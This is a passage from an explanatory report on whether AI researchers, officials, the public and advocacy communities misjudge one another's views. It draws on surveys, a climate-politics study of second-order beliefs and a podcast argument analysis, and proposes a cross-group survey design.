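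The public's answers elsewhere give some reason to doubt the majority view. Most researchers share the public's concern about disinformation, which suggests that misunderstanding doesn't explain it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Those who hold the majority view may have been thinking of other fears, such as machines taking over. Ignorance can also make people worry too little. In the Pew survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers' jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

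O'Donovan and colleagues note that scientists have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. In their survey, company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, but similar shares in every sector thought most people do not understand those risks. The belief that the public worries too much matters more for an acceptance criterion, because a company that regards a public demand as a mistake may try to educate people rather than meet it.

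Governments that fail to act on public concern may understand it but have other priorities. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens. To find out whether officials also misunderstand citizens, a researcher would have to ask them what they thought the citizens wanted.

A group's views can also change faster than other groups' impressions of them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulating AI rose from 56% of 524 officials in 2022 to 74% of 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone still relying on the 2022 survey a year later would have underestimated support by 18 points.

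### Communities that misjudge their own members

The most direct tests of how well people in AI predict each other's views have asked them about their own community. AE Studio, which has its own AI alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Respondents first rated statements in the form "I think X" and later rated them again in the form "I think the community believes X" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

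The researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they were less accurate about when colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the rest of the community did. They also predicted that colleagues would see safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable, although most thought the two were compatible.

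Accuracy therefore varied by topic. This may be because people discuss research directions openly in papers and at conferences, while a few prominent people can dominate discussion of when AGI will arrive, and listeners may mistake their opinions for everyone's. AE Studio did not test this explanation.

AE Studio put similar questions to about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they rated how promising work on AI risk is at 3.84 on a five-point scale, and predicted that the community would rate it at 4.43. They thought AI risk was less promising than causes such as global health, but expected other members to put it near the top.

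The second survey shows how much results can depend on the sample. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on two online forums, and a critic objected that the results did not match an earlier, larger survey of the movement. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the organisers replied that almost all their respondents were highly engaged members, and that respondents' predictions of the movement's views were closer to the earlier survey's results than their own answers were. Respondents' picture of the movement could have been out of date. Equally, they could have predicted its views correctly while being an unusual sample themselves, in which case there was no misreading.

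*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* provides a smaller case. Its author had predicted that more than 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the chance of a permanent disaster from unsolved safety problems above 10%. Of the 19 relevant respondents, 11 (58%) did. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, so the prediction was probably too high, but it is unclear by how much. The author thought changes in the field since 2017 might partly explain the difference.

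None of these surveys asked one group to predict another's views. A search of research preprints found no study in which governments, funders, civil society groups and developers predicted one another's criteria, although one may exist elsewhere. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) comes closer than most because it compares the American public with 100 influential figures in AI chosen by *Time* magazine, but it too compares the groups' own views, not their predictions of each other's.

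### A better test, from climate politics

The best model for a proper test comes from research on climate change. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys from 2014 to 2016, with respondents including members of the American and Chinese publics, 1,054 international relations scholars and just over 100 senior US congressional staff. People gave their own view on statements such as "global warming is happening" and then estimated what percentage of a population would agree.

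Two errors appeared in almost every group. People's estimates leaned towards their own opinion, which psychologists call egocentric bias, and most people underestimated how many others accepted climate change or supported action on it. For example, 64% of Americans expected the United States to meet its goals under a 2014 climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed that 59% of Americans agreed, and those who did not expect it guessed 40%.

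Political professionals made the same errors. Congressional staff who favoured regulating carbon dioxide and those who opposed it both underestimated public support for regulation, though those in favour gave higher estimates. If people with strong reasons to know what voters think get it wrong on a subject with years of polling, developers and regulators may well misjudge each other on AI, where there is far less polling.

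People were better at explaining one another's views than at estimating how many people held them. Mildenberger and Tingley asked respondents to write down the reasons people would give for accepting or rejecting climate change. Believers and sceptics described both sides' reasons in much the same way. The AI surveys have not tested whether people can explain one another's reasons, and doing so would be a fairer way to examine researchers' belief that misunderstanding drives public concern.

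The study also tested whether correcting a misreading changes support for the climate agreement. In an experiment with 2,073 American adults, a randomly chosen group learned that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Their support rose by an average of 0.35 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Mildenberger and Tingley estimated that 0.09 points of this rise came from a change in respondents' beliefs about how many Chinese people expected China to keep its promises. They describe this share as nearly 40% of the effect, but 0.09 is about a quarter of 0.35.

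The experiment corrected the beliefs of ordinary Americans but not those of the scholars or congressional staff, so it cannot show whether officials or executives would change their position after learning they had misread others.

### How far the climate study carries over

Second-order beliefs matter in practice for both climate policy and frontier AI. A country that cuts emissions bears the cost itself, but gets most of the benefit only if others cut theirs too. The argument over Anthropic's pledge to pause centred on the same problem. Even if every leading company were willing to pause provided the others did, none would pause if each believed its rivals would carry on.

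The comparison is weaker in other respects. Pollsters can sample a country's population, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. A few executives decide whether to pause, so averaging staff opinions would not predict the decision. An executive who knows that rivals will see the answers may also overstate how cautious the company would be, just as a campaigner may demand zero harm as an opening position. Chinese respondents had much less reason to answer strategically in surveys about global warming.

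A survey would also need separate questions on the measure, the limit and the way of checking, because an acceptance criterion is more complicated than a statement to agree or disagree with. Two groups might predict each other's limit correctly but be wrong about which harm the other wants to measure, as could easily have happened with Amsterdam's four measures of unfairness.

Such a survey could ask members of all four groups for their own criteria, then ask each person to predict the answers of one other group, chosen at random. Mildenberger and Tingley similarly asked each member of their American online panel to estimate opinion in either the United States or China, so that one estimate would not influence the other. The proposed survey could then show the true answers to a random half of the respondents and ask everybody whether they would accept a particular compromise.

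The test would need many more people than most surveys of AI specialists have attracted. The 95% margin of error for a share near one half is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

With 24 people in a group, about as many as the private sector had in the threshold survey, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so a misreading of 10 points could not be distinguished from chance. The margin falls to about 10 points with 100 people and about 5 with 400. Officials and campaigners who work on AI probably number in the thousands, but it may be hard to find as many funders' staff.

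### How much disagreement does misreading cause?

Several findings suggest that misreading matters. Experts and the public want similar things from regulation, yet more than half of the researchers in one survey attributed other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding. Even close communities misjudge their own members. Imagined differences can also do harm by themselves. Mildenberger and Tingley describe a 1993 experiment in which negotiators with similar beliefs found it harder to cooperate after researchers led them to think their beliefs differed.

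People on opposite sides of the AI debate also contradict each other less often than their reputations suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. Only 37% of the pairs about jobs conflicted, and 26% of those about human relationships. For instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but differ on whether a few people will take most of the gains and whether displaced workers will recover without government help.

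On existential risk, however, 82% of the pairs conflicted. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly dangerous capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Anybody who thinks LeCun does not care about extinction has misread him, but correcting that mistake would not resolve the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues trace most of the conflict over existential risk and jobs to different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Definitions and values matter more in arguments over AI companions.

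These results come from a language model's analysis of what podcast guests said, though human coders checked the arguments extracted for 30 speakers. The results also do not show what the guests believed about one another.

Koçak and colleagues cite a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk held structured discussions for months, yet their views converged little. The experts had ample opportunity to correct any misreading of one another, so this is probably the best evidence that misreading is not the main cause of that dispute.

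The climate experiment also suggests that corrections have modest effects, since a rise of 0.35 points is 3.5% of a scale ten points wide. In the threshold survey, the largest gaps between private-sector respondents and everyone else were 20% to 24% of the scale's width. A correction that moved answers by 3.5% of that width would close about a sixth of such a gap. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different subjects and populations, and correcting a larger misreading might produce a larger change.

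Misreading is most likely to matter where the groups' actual views are close, such as on whether governments should regulate more. It explains much less of the disagreement where a policy would burden people differently. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to scoring welfare applicants at all, whichever measure of fairness the city chose. If officials had predicted this in 2021, they might have saved the cost of the pilot, but the council would still have objected.
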